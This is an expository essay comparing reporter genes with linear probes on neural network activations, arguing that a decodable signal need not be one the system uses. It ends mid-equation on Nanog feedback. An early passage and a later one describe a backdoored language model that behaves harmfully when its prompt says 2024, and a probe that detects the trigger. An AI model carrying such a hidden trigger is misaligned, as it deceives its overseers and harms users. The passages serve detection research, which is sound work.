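# Reporter genes and linear probes: does a readable signal show what a system uses?

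## What reporter genes and linear probes measure

A reporter gene is a gene that biologists add to a cell because its product is easy to detect, usually as colour or light. A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers inside an artificial neural network. Both are readouts, signals that observers use to infer the state of a system that is hard to inspect directly.

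A mouse embryonic stem cell, for example, carries two copies of *Nanog*, a gene whose protein helps keep the cell pluripotent, meaning able to develop into any tissue of the body. Biologists can replace one copy with the gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP), so that the cell glows when that stretch of its genome is active. *Nanog Fluctuations in Embryonic Stem Cells Highlight the Problem of Measurement* (Smith, Stumpf and colleagues, 2017) reviews early experiments with such cells. Some cells in a dish glowed and others hardly did, and Nanog seemed to rise and fall at random in individual cells. A cell resisted cues to specialise while its Nanog was high and responded to them while it was low.

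The other example is a language model with a harmful policy that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The model behaves normally when the year in its prompt is 2023 and harmfully when the year is 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for this policy in 2024. They recorded the network's internal numbers after a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, with the answer yes and with the answer no, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored new inputs along the resulting direction. In more than 99% of random pairings, an input with the trigger scored higher than one without, although the prompts used to build the detector contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

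Both signals are clear and support predictions. A bright cell will probably resist differentiation, and a high-scoring input will probably trigger the harmful policy. Stronger claims need further evidence, for example that this particular cell contains a lot of Nanog protein, or that the network uses this particular direction to produce the harmful behavior. The kind of evidence needed depends on how the readout works.

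### Three designs of reporter

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a step called transcription, and builds the protein from that copy. Transcription begins at the promoter, a stretch of DNA at the start of the gene. Promoters often drive only a low level of transcription by themselves. Enhancers, which can lie many thousands of DNA letters away, raise that level when the right proteins bind to them. Different cell types rely on different enhancers, so different genes are active in different tissues even though the genome is the same.

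The simplest reporter tests a piece of this regulatory DNA. A biologist joins the piece to a minimal promoter and a gene with a visible product, puts the construct into cells, and looks for the product. The *lacZ* gene makes an enzyme that turns an added chemical blue. Luciferase, the enzyme behind a firefly's light, makes cells glow once they receive its fuel. Biologists discovered enhancers with a similar test more than forty years ago, when they found that short sequences from the virus SV40 boosted transcription from a minimal promoter regardless of their direction or distance (Thomas and Buecker, 2023, *What is an enhancer?*). Such a reporter measures regulatory activity, meaning whether this DNA can switch on a gene in this kind of cell under these conditions. It does not measure where the cell's own proteins are or how much of each there is, because none of them is part of the construct.

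GFP, a protein from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*, removed the need to add a chemical. Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed in 1994 that other organisms could make GFP and that it glowed inside them, and biologists began to use it as a tracer in living cells. Early attempts in plants gave only a weak signal because plant cells cut a piece out of the gene's RNA copy as if it were an intron (a segment that cells normally remove). Researchers fixed this by changing the gene's sequence.

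GFP also made it practical to follow a protein around a living cell. Biologists use GFP as a fusion tag by joining its coding DNA to that of the protein under study, so that the cell makes both as one molecule and the light goes where the protein goes. Tanz, Castleden and colleagues (2013) review the method in plants in *Fluorescent protein tagging as a tool to define the subcellular distribution*. GFP alone spreads through the main body of a plant cell and is small enough to enter the nucleus too. If a fusion glows only in the chloroplasts, the attached protein must have taken it there. A tag therefore shows where a protein goes, provided that it does not mask the part of the protein that directs it there.

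Whether a fusion tag also reports abundance depends on the promoter. Plant biologists often put the fusion under a strong viral promoter instead of the gene's own, and the cell may then make far more of the tagged protein than it would of the natural one. The brightness then mostly reflects the choice of promoter. Antibodies can detect the untagged protein, but Christopher, Geladaki and colleagues (2021), in *Subcellular Transcriptomics and Proteomics*, point out that staining the inside of a cell with antibodies requires fixing the cell and making its membranes permeable first. Fixing kills the cell, so this method gives only a single snapshot, whereas a tagged protein can be observed in a live cell. The preparation can also move or wash out proteins.

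The glowing stem cell carries a knock-in reporter, which sits at the gene's own place in the genome. In the cell line that Smith and colleagues studied, GFP and an antibiotic-resistance gene replace the *Nanog* coding sequence on one of the gene's two copies. The surrounding regulatory DNA drives GFP from that copy and Nanog from the other. The glow directly measures only the activity of the altered copy. Researchers have used it to measure Nanog protein, but this works in a single cell only if the two copies switch on and off together.

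Smith and colleagues worked out when that happens in a very simple model. Let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of RNA molecules from the two copies, let a shared regulator with concentration x drive both, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be each copy's rate of production (per unit of regulator) divided by its rate of decay. Then

Cov(m₁, m₂) = λ₁ λ₂ Var(x).

If the regulator never fluctuates, the right-hand side is zero, and the amount of RNA from one copy carries no information about the amount from the other in the same cell. Yet if the copies have the same kinetics, their histograms across the whole population will match. A knock-in reporter can therefore give the correct distribution of RNA levels in a population without giving any information about the level in each cell. The model also implies that noise in the regulator makes the reporter more accurate in individual cells, because shared fluctuations cause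 the RNA levels of the two copies to rise and fall together.

Another drawback of the knock-in is that the cell loses one working copy of *Nanog*. When measuring something changes it, the change is called back-action. Smith and colleagues compare it to the measurement problem in quantum physics, and biologists have designed reporters to limit it. One design keeps the gene's coding sequence intact and links the reporter to it through a short peptide that splits itself after the cell has made it. Another leaves both native copies alone and adds a large extra piece of DNA, a bacterial artificial chromosome, that carries the reporter under the control of the *Nanog* promoter. Abranches, Bekman and Henrique (2013), in *Generation and Characterization of a Novel Mouse Embryonic Stem Cell Line*, built a stem cell line this way.

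### From activations to a probe score

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one. That list is the token's activation vector, h. At each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately, and the model adds both results to the list. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Barez and colleagues use, the vector after layer ℓ is

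h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h₀ encodes the token itself, and a_k and m_k are the contributions of the attention module and the feed-forward network at layer k.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish sentences with a singular subject from sentences with a plural one. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, records h at one layer and one token position, and stores each vector with a label y, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Next comes the probe itself, which has one weight for each number in h and one constant:

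score = w·h + b.

The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of "plural". A standard optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples. This average, the cross-entropy loss, is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. Finally, the researcher fixes w and b and measures accuracy or loss on sentences not used in the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise do well by memorising its examples.

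The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation vector lies along it. The sleeper-agent detector has the same form, but MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated w from a difference of averages, without using an optimiser. For a property with more than two values, researchers replace w with a matrix and the probability function with its many-class version, the softmax.

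Alain and Bengio (2016) gave an early and influential account of the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a probe to each of many layers of image classifiers and measured how well it could predict the correct category of the image. They trained the probes without changing the model, and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block measured.

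Alain and Bengio explain that decline by saying that deeper layers rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can pick up. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier, not how much information the layer holds. Even untrained layers can make a property more accessible. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the random early layers alone brought the probes' error down from 8% to 2% before any training. Results like that are one reason later researchers compare probes against controls.

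### Decodable, used, necessary and sufficient

Language researchers usually call a probe that predicts categories a *probing classifier*. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of the quality of the network's representations, or of how readable or extractable the information in them is. The most cautious interpretation is that the property is decodable, meaning that a given kind of readout can predict it from the system's internal state better than chance and better than suitable controls. A more flexible probe may succeed where a linear one fails, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that a flexible probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

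A system uses an internal signal when changing that signal, with everything else held fixed, changes what the system does. This definition follows the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner (2024) apply to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable is held fixed. They use a pond as an example of a system with a signal that can be decoded but isn't used. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond does nothing with it.

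"Necessary" and "sufficient" are stricter terms for what an intervention can establish. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A system can use a component that is not necessary, because another component may do the same job once the first is removed.

Biologists also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Thomas and Buecker describe *lacZ* and luciferase assays as tests of sufficiency, since they show whether a piece of DNA can activate transcription from a minimal promoter. Deleting the piece from its natural place in the genome tests whether the gene needs it. In an enhancer assay, the biologist intervenes by supplying the DNA, so a positive result is causal evidence about that DNA, although in an artificial setting. Fitting a linear probe to stored activations, by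 contrast, does not intervene on the network, and the probe's accuracy is evidence of neither necessity nor sufficiency.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information, and suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention. In their view, high accuracy does not show that the model uses a property, and low accuracy does not show that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. The sleeper-agent detector is a sound use by this standard because its purpose is detection. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed its success to the triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many different directions would separate them. Good separation along one direction therefore does not show that the network's behaviour depends on that direction.

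### What representing a feature takes

Philosophers of cognitive science ask more of a representation than that it carry information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
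- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. The behaviour of someone navigating by the map depends on the streets but not on the ink, so for that person the map represents the streets and not the ink. If the person could do nothing with the map except soak up spilled milk, even the street information would fail the second condition. Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed, so the map still represents the streets for someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold it the wrong way round.

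Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation: the activations bear information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word.

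A short argument from information theory connects probing to the first criterion. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never be lower than H(Z | h). A low loss on test data therefore puts a floor under the mutual information, and Harding treats a successful probe as the practical test of whether the information criterion holds. But the argument mentions only the activations and the labels. If someone replaced every later layer of the network with random numbers, the probe would score exactly the same.

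Harding uses intervention to assess the use criterion. In the sentence "The man with the children … at us", for example, the model has to prefer "waves" to "wave". If it relies on information about whether each noun is singular or plural, then reducing that information in h, while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, should make the two verbs about equally likely. Both parts are difficult in practice, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, and h also carries information about other properties, which an imprecise intervention would damage. Standard probing avoids these difficulties by testing only the information criterion.

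### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to biology, particularly neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who study brains and those who study artificial networks share the challenge of explaining how distributed mechanisms produce complex behaviour, and that looking at single neurons is often not enough for either. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines probes for both biological and artificial networks and credits neuroscience with decades of earlier use. Millière and Buckner compare interventions on networks to gene knockouts, in which biologists remove a gene to learn what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) suggest that interpretability might serve as "a microscope of sorts" for studying biology itself, through models trained on biological data.

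With both reporter genes and linear probes, an observer measures a proxy that is easy to see in place of a target that is hard to see, and assumes that the two change together. GFP stands in for Nanog, and a weighted sum of activations stands in for the presence of a trigger. The stem cell does not need GFP, and the language model never receives the probe's score, so any question about what the system uses is about the target.

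Reporter genes and linear probes differ in how the proxy comes to track the target. A cell's own machinery makes GFP, so a chain of physical causes links the regulatory DNA to the light. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can end up tracking something else that varies with the labels. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for parts of speech that may instead be detecting how common each word is.

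Reporters and probes also differ in back-action, the effect of a measurement on the system being measured. A cell with a reporter has to make extra protein and may have lost a gene to make room for the reporter. Smith and colleagues found that some *Nanog* reporters alter the feedback loops they are meant to monitor. A probe on a frozen model has no back-action, because the researcher computes its score from stored numbers and can delete the probe afterwards. The researcher can also run the same input through the same weights again to compare a changed network with an unchanged one. A biologist cannot rerun the same cell without its reporter, and has to compare it with other cells.

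## Why a signal can be read without being used

A signal can be readable but unused even in a system with two or three variables, small enough to check by hand, so the complexity of cells and language models is not the cause.

### Two gene copies under one regulator

For a *Nanog* knock-in reporter, the model from Smith and colleagues gives the covariance between the two copies' RNA counts as λ₁λ₂Var(x), where x is the concentration of the shared regulator. A correlation is easier to interpret than a covariance, but calculating it requires the variance of a single count. At any fixed x the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Random production therefore contributes λE(x) to the variance, where E(x) is the average of x, and movements of x contribute another λ²Var(x). For two identical copies, dividing the covariance by this total gives

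correlation = λVar(x) / (E(x) + λVar(x)).

If λ is 50 for both copies, as in Smith and colleagues' illustrations, and x averages 1, each copy has 50 RNA molecules on average. The correlation is then zero when x is constant, 1/2 when Var(x) = 0.02, and 25/26, or about 0.96, when Var(x) = 0.5.

Suppose a biologist finds a cell with 102 reporter RNAs, 52 more than average. The best straight-line prediction for the intact copy is 50 plus the correlation times 52. The table compares this with the model's prediction when the biologist instead picks a random cell and injects reporter RNA until the count reaches 102.

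| Var(x) | Correlation | Expected RNA from the intact copy, 102 reporter RNAs found | Expected RNA from the intact copy, reporter RNA injected up to 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 76 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 100 | 50 |

The prediction works because a cell with a lot of reporter RNA probably had a lot of regulator, which also acted on the intact copy. The injection doesn't affect the intact copy because the model has no path from one copy to the other.

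Real genes also switch on and off in bursts, which weakens the correlation between the reporter and the intact copy. Smith and colleagues extend the model to copies that switch slowly and independently between a high rate λ₊ and a low rate λ₋. If each copy spends a fraction w of its time at the high rate, the covariance becomes (wλ₊ + (1 − w)λ₋)²Var(x). If each copy is on half the time, with λ₊ = 50 and λ₋ = 0, the covariance falls to a quarter of its earlier value. At Var(x) = 0.5, the correlation drops from 0.96 to just under 0.25, because the intact copy may be off while the reporter is on.

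The reporter's DNA is the same in all these cases, but the reporter's accuracy depends on how much the regulator fluctuates and how the gene bursts. The designer may not know either. Smith and colleagues therefore advise checking a reporter in every experimental condition, because it can work in one condition and fail in another, even in the same cells.

### An unread copy

An even smaller example shows the same gap inside a network. Suppose a network receives one bit b, either 0 or 1, and stores it twice, so that its activations are h = (b, b). Its output is

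y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂.

A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers b perfectly from the second coordinate, h₂. But the network computes its output only from h₁, so setting h₂ to 0, 1 or 17 leaves the output unchanged.

More probing data would not show which coordinate the network uses. A second network with the output weights swapped would use only h₂, yet it would have the same activations and outputs as the first on every input. Any method that relies only on activations and outputs must therefore give the same answer for both networks, and if that answer is a single coordinate, it is wrong for one of them. The probe's weights do not show this either. Every probe with weights (a, 1 − a) predicts b perfectly, and a fitting procedure that favors small weights will produce (½, ½), which matches neither network.

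Su and Zhang (2026) use a slightly different example in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* to prove that decodability does not imply use. Their representation has two independent coordinates, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe reads M exactly from the first coordinate, but changing M never affects the output. In the network with the unread copy, by contrast, the output does depend on the bit, through h₁.

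The difference matters because Su and Zhang define use by intervening on the property itself. A classifier uses M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. By that definition, the network with two copies uses b, since changing b at the input changes both coordinates and therefore the output. It still does not use h₂. If editing the input changes the output, that shows the network depends on the property, but not that it depends on the place where the probe found it.

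Trained networks contain something close to unread copies. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images, using an activation vector for each patch of the image. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors for patches that contained objects, but overwriting those vectors with activations from another input no longer affected the predictions.

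### Presence is cheap

Copies like these are less surprising given how little information about its input a transformer loses. By the data processing inequality, later layers cannot gain information about the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out what follows if processing does not destroy any either. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical property and h = f(S) the activations for the whole sentence. Because h comes from S,

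I(T; S) ≥ I(T; h).

If no two sentences produce the same activations, f has an inverse, and S = f⁻¹(h) is likewise a function of h. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the two quantities are equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever the network has learned.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences never share activations, and called the assumption mild. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the network's weights. For standard components this function is real-analytic, a kind of smoothness that forces it to be zero either everywhere or only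 on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always gives the two prompts different final activations. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move the weights into the set where this happens.

The theorem has exceptions, such as networks that round their numbers coarsely or give two words identical starting vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that produced the same activations. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation.

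If a whole prompt can be recovered from any layer, so can every property the prompt determines, such as whether its fortieth letter is a vowel. Finding information at a layer is therefore almost no evidence that the network computed that information and used it.

Layers differ in how easily a readout can extract the information they carry. *Conditional probing* (2021) illustrates this with a representation that assigns every sentence its own whole number. The number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, an early language model, but it is far less useful. The paper therefore measures V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions can extract. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from layer to layer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological example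 in which the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder cannot recover it until the brain has processed the signals further.

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that information can be present in a representation but hard to extract. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any representation, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations. In Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. BERT's activations determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so perfect probes would have left no more uncertainty with BERT than with fastText. The Turkish result arose because the information was harder to extract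 from BERT with the data available.

### Probe weights are not a map of the signal

Even when a network does use a property, a probe's weights can be misleading about where it is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurement channels. One picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance n, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

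x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

Let x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where the signal s and the disturbance n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear probe for s has weights w = (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. The two weights are equal in size, even though x₂ alone contains no information about s. The weight on x₂ cancels the n in x₁.

The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two experimental conditions differ on average in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the second 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92. Haufe and colleagues note that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and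 miss the right tissue.

Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels, Σ. For the two-channel example this matrix has the variances 2 and 1 on its diagonal and the covariance 1 off it, so

Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The result, which Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, is the covariance of each channel with the probe's output. It correctly places s in the first channel only. With several probes, the correction also has to divide out the covariance among their outputs. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. The same arithmetic applies to a probe on a network's activations, so ranking neurons by the size of their probe weights is risky.

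It also affects attempts to delete a signal. A natural way to remove s is to project out the probe's direction, that is, to subtract from x its component along w. The probe's score is w·x = s and the squared length of w is 2, so the subtraction leaves

x − (s/2)(1, −1) = (n + s/2, n + s/2).

The old probe now returns zero on every input, but s can still be partly recovered. Both coordinates have a covariance of 1/2 with s and a variance of 1.25, so their correlation with s is 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. A newly trained probe would recover a fifth of the variance of s. The projection has also put s into the second coordinate, which previously contained only n. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which does not contain s. Methods for erasing a concept from a real network have to deal with the same problem.

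Pushing activations along the probe's weights has a similar side effect. Adding (1, −1) to x produces the same activations as raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1. If later layers depend on n and ignore s, the output will change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses s. Adding the corrected pattern, (1, 0), changes only s, so it is a better choice for an intervention. But the pattern comes from the same passive recordings as the probe and cannot show whether later layers use s.

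### What linear accessibility is evidence for

A defender of probing can accept all three examples and still argue that a successful linear probe is some evidence of use, because the network's next module could pick out the same property in a single step. Attention and feed-forward modules begin by multiplying a rescaled activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, so the first numbers they compute are weighted sums much like a probe's score. Baker and colleagues describe the same reasoning in neuroscience, where researchers often treat linear decodability as a proxy for what the next brain area could read out.

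An activation vector has limited room, and gradient descent changes weights to reduce the network's loss. So if a property is hard to read from the input but easy to read from a later layer, training has probably made it accessible because some later computation benefits. The theorem about reversible transformers doesn't undermine this argument, since it concerns whether information is present, not how easily it can be read.

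In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks on a simulated wave whose state consists of 32 numbers. When the task was to predict the next state, a linear probe recovered the wave's energy with an R² of only 0.13, meaning it explained 13% of the variance. When the task required the energy, the R² was 0.99. Predicting the next state did not require an explicit energy signal, and the network trained to do it had not developed a good one.

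How strongly a successful probe suggests that a network uses a property depends on how often probes also succeed on properties it does not use. Suppose linear probes succeed on 90% of the properties a network uses and 30% of those it does not. If the odds that the network uses a property were even beforehand, a successful probe should raise them to three to one. If probes also succeed on 90% of unused properties, a success should leave the odds unchanged. The success rate on unused properties is rarely known, and it is likely to be high in at least three situations.

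A signal can be readable because it is a by-product of other computation. Liao and Cao also trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe recovered the energy from its hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the activations along the probe's direction with the value from another state and ran the rest of the network. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. A pendulum's state is only two numbers, its angle and speed, and the energy is a smooth function of them. A hidden layer that computes many nonlinear functions of two numbers will probably allow a good linear estimate of the energy even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. This is less likely for the wave, whose state is 32 numbers.

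The pendulum result is weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't use the energy signal. Liao and Cao moved the activations along the probe's weights, but the two-channel example shows that the energy may vary along a different direction. They also acknowledge that overwriting one direction leaves any parallel copies of the signal intact, so their method can underestimate how much the network uses it. In their contrasting case, the energy direction did affect the output, but this was a new output trained on the same frozen hidden layer to predict how far the pendulum would swing. That shows that the energy signal was usable, but not whether the original network used it.

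Other evidence for by-products does not depend on that method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. It also cites a similar finding in people. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

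Correlated inputs cause a different failure, in which the network may well use the signal but the probe is named for the wrong property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) is about vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. Suppose that in every recording the robot lifts a mug at the same stage of its task. A probe trained to read the mug's height might then be reading task progress instead, much as a reporter's glow reflects the shared regulator. If the correlation between height and progress were 0.96, progress alone would explain about 92% of the variance in height.

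In the paper, weak decodability means that a probe succeeds on ordinary held-out data. Strong decodability requires the probe to remain accurate when researchers alter the relevant part of the input, for instance by generating images in which the mug is higher. That test can expose a probe that relies on a correlated property. It doesn't show whether editing the signal inside the model changes the robot's actions, which the paper calls steerability.

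The third situation arises in systems that do more than one thing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The wall's texture is irrelevant to finding the way through, but it matters if the rat looks for a place to climb out. A signal can also have a delayed effect by changing what the system stores in memory. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so keeping a property accessible may be useful even if that property plays no part in the task under study. In that case, linear accessibility is evidence that the model uses the property somewhere, but an experiment on a single task could miss that use.

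If a linear probe fails to find a property, that is also only weak evidence that the system doesn't use it, because later layers can read information nonlinearly. Baker and colleagues point out that even single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. They add that brain connections are sparse, so the brain may be unable to form some of the weighted sums that a decoder can. In the counting transformers, patching the object vectors in the middle layers changed the predicted count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those vectors.

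## Tagged and untagged cells compared

In the worked examples, the readout did not change the system. Biologists can test whether a real reporter changes the cell by measuring the same quantity in cells with and without it, using a method that does not depend on the reporter. Such methods are often hard to find, because biologists usually add a reporter when they have no other way to follow a molecule in a living cell.

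### Clusters in dividing bacteria

Clp proteases are bacterial complexes that cut up damaged or unneeded proteins. When biologists attached fluorescent tags to them, they often saw one or two bright spots, called foci, in each cell. *Localization of general and regulatory proteolysis in Bacillus subtilis cells*, for example, reports a focus of GFP-tagged ClpP, the cutting part of the complex, in 70–80% of cells at any given moment. Most of these foci lay near where the cell divides.

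Landgraf, Okumus and colleagues (2012), in *Segregation of molecules at cell division reveals native protein localization*, checked such foci in *Escherichia coli* with a method that needs no tag on the protease. It relies on how unequally two daughter cells share a protein when their mother divides. Suppose the mother has N molecules that move independently, so that each ends up in either daughter with probability 1/2. If D is the difference between the daughters' shares, the average of D² is N. If the molecules instead travel in clusters of s, there are N/s clusters, each of which adds or subtracts s, and

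average of D² = (N/s) · s² = sN.

With 400 independent molecules, the two daughter cells typically differ by √400 = 20, for example 210 in one and 190 in the other. If all 400 sit in a single focus, one daughter gets all of them. A biologist can detect this without seeing the protease, because the daughter that inherits the focus will break down the protease's targets much faster. Small clusters are harder to detect, since groups of four would only raise the typical difference from 20 to 40.

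Landgraf and colleagues found that Clp proteases spread evenly through *E. coli* cells. The foci came from the tags.

Many fluorescent proteins stick weakly to others of their kind. This matters little for a protein that works alone, because its one tag can join it to only one other molecule. ClpP has fourteen identical subunits, so a fully tagged complex has fourteen sticky points. If each tag has a probability p of sticking to a tag on another complex, a complex reached through one link has thirteen other tags, which link it to 13p further complexes on average. A cluster can keep growing if 13p is greater than 1, which requires only about 8% of the tags to stick. This calculation ignores loops, where tags link complexes already in the same cluster. It also ignores an effect in the other direction, because one link holds two complexes close together and makes a second link between them more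 likely.

Consistent with this explanation, Landgraf and colleagues found that many common fluorescent proteins caused severe mislocalisation when fused to proteins that assemble from identical subunits. They then retagged five other proteins that researchers had reported in foci, using the least sticky fluorescent protein they had tested. The results suggest that the original tags had caused those foci too.

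Clp proteases may still form real foci in other species. *Staphylococcus aureus ClpX localizes at the division septum* describes single foci of ClpX (a partner of ClpP) labelled with a yellow fluorescent tag. Only 51% of the cells showed any signal, and after division the focus seemed to be in just one of the two daughters. Either a natural cluster or one held together by the tags would produce this pattern. Comparing the daughters of untagged cells could distinguish the two.

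### The MreB helix

MreB helps rod-shaped bacteria keep their shape. It is a bacterial relative of actin, the protein that forms filaments in animal cells. In early fluorescence images, MreB seemed to wind around the cell as a long helix just beneath the membrane. According to the review *Cell Cycle Machinery in Bacillus subtilis*, this excited biologists because a helix could guide the machinery that builds the cell wall, so the geometry of one protein would directly determine the shape of the cell.

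Swulius and Jensen (2012), in *The Helical MreB Cytoskeleton in Escherichia coli MC1000/pLE7 Is an Artifact*, looked for the helix with electron cryotomography, which combines electron microscope images of a frozen cell, taken from many angles, into a three-dimensional picture. The technique doesn't need fluorescence, so it can show tagged and untagged proteins equally well. MreB formed long helices when it had yellow fluorescent protein (YFP) at its N-terminus, the end of the protein that the cell makes first. Untagged MreB formed none, even in cells that made just as much of it, which rules out overproduction as the cause. MreB with the red fluorescent protein mCherry inserted into an internal loop also formed none.

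Swulius and Jensen conclude that the placement of the tag caused the helices. Their comparison with untagged MreB is strong evidence against the YFP construct as a whole, but weaker evidence about placement, because the two tagged versions differed in both tag position and fluorescent protein. Putting YFP in the loop, or mCherry at the N-terminus, would separate the two explanations.

Other work counted against a long helix. *Long helical filaments are not seen encircling cells in electron cryotomograms* reports that a search of six rod-shaped species found no helical filaments longer than 80 nanometres along the inner membrane. In 2011 three groups used fluorescence microscopy to show that MreB forms patches or short filaments that travel around the cell's circumference. The review *Shedding light on biology of bacterial cells* adds that this movement depends on the synthesis of peptidoglycan,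 the mesh that strengthens the wall.

Some published helices may have come from misread images of cells whose tags were harmless, rather than from the YFP tag. Swulius and Jensen could tell the YFP helices from the patches of mCherry-tagged MreB with an ordinary light microscope, and they suggest that many researchers had interpreted patchy images as helices.

YFP doesn't always distort MreB. *Polymerization of Bacillus subtilis MreB on a lipid membrane* describes a test with purified protein in which 0.1 micromolar YFP-tagged MreB formed no long filaments by itself. When the researchers added 10 micromolar untagged MreB, long filaments appeared that looked the same as those formed by 10 micromolar of the tagged protein. About 99% of the MreB in the mixture had no tag, so the tag very probably did not cause these filaments. The test does not show how MreB is arranged in a living cell.

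### Nanog with one gene copy missing

A *Nanog* knock-in reporter can do more to a cell than halve its Nanog. Smith and colleagues showed that Nanog raises its own production, both directly and through other genes, and that halving the supply weakens this positive feedback.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the concentrations of Nanog protein from the two copies, and n = n₁ + n₂ their total. In Smith and colleagues' model the output of the first copy follows

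dn₁/dt = c_b + c_f n^H/(K^H + n^H) − c_d n₁,

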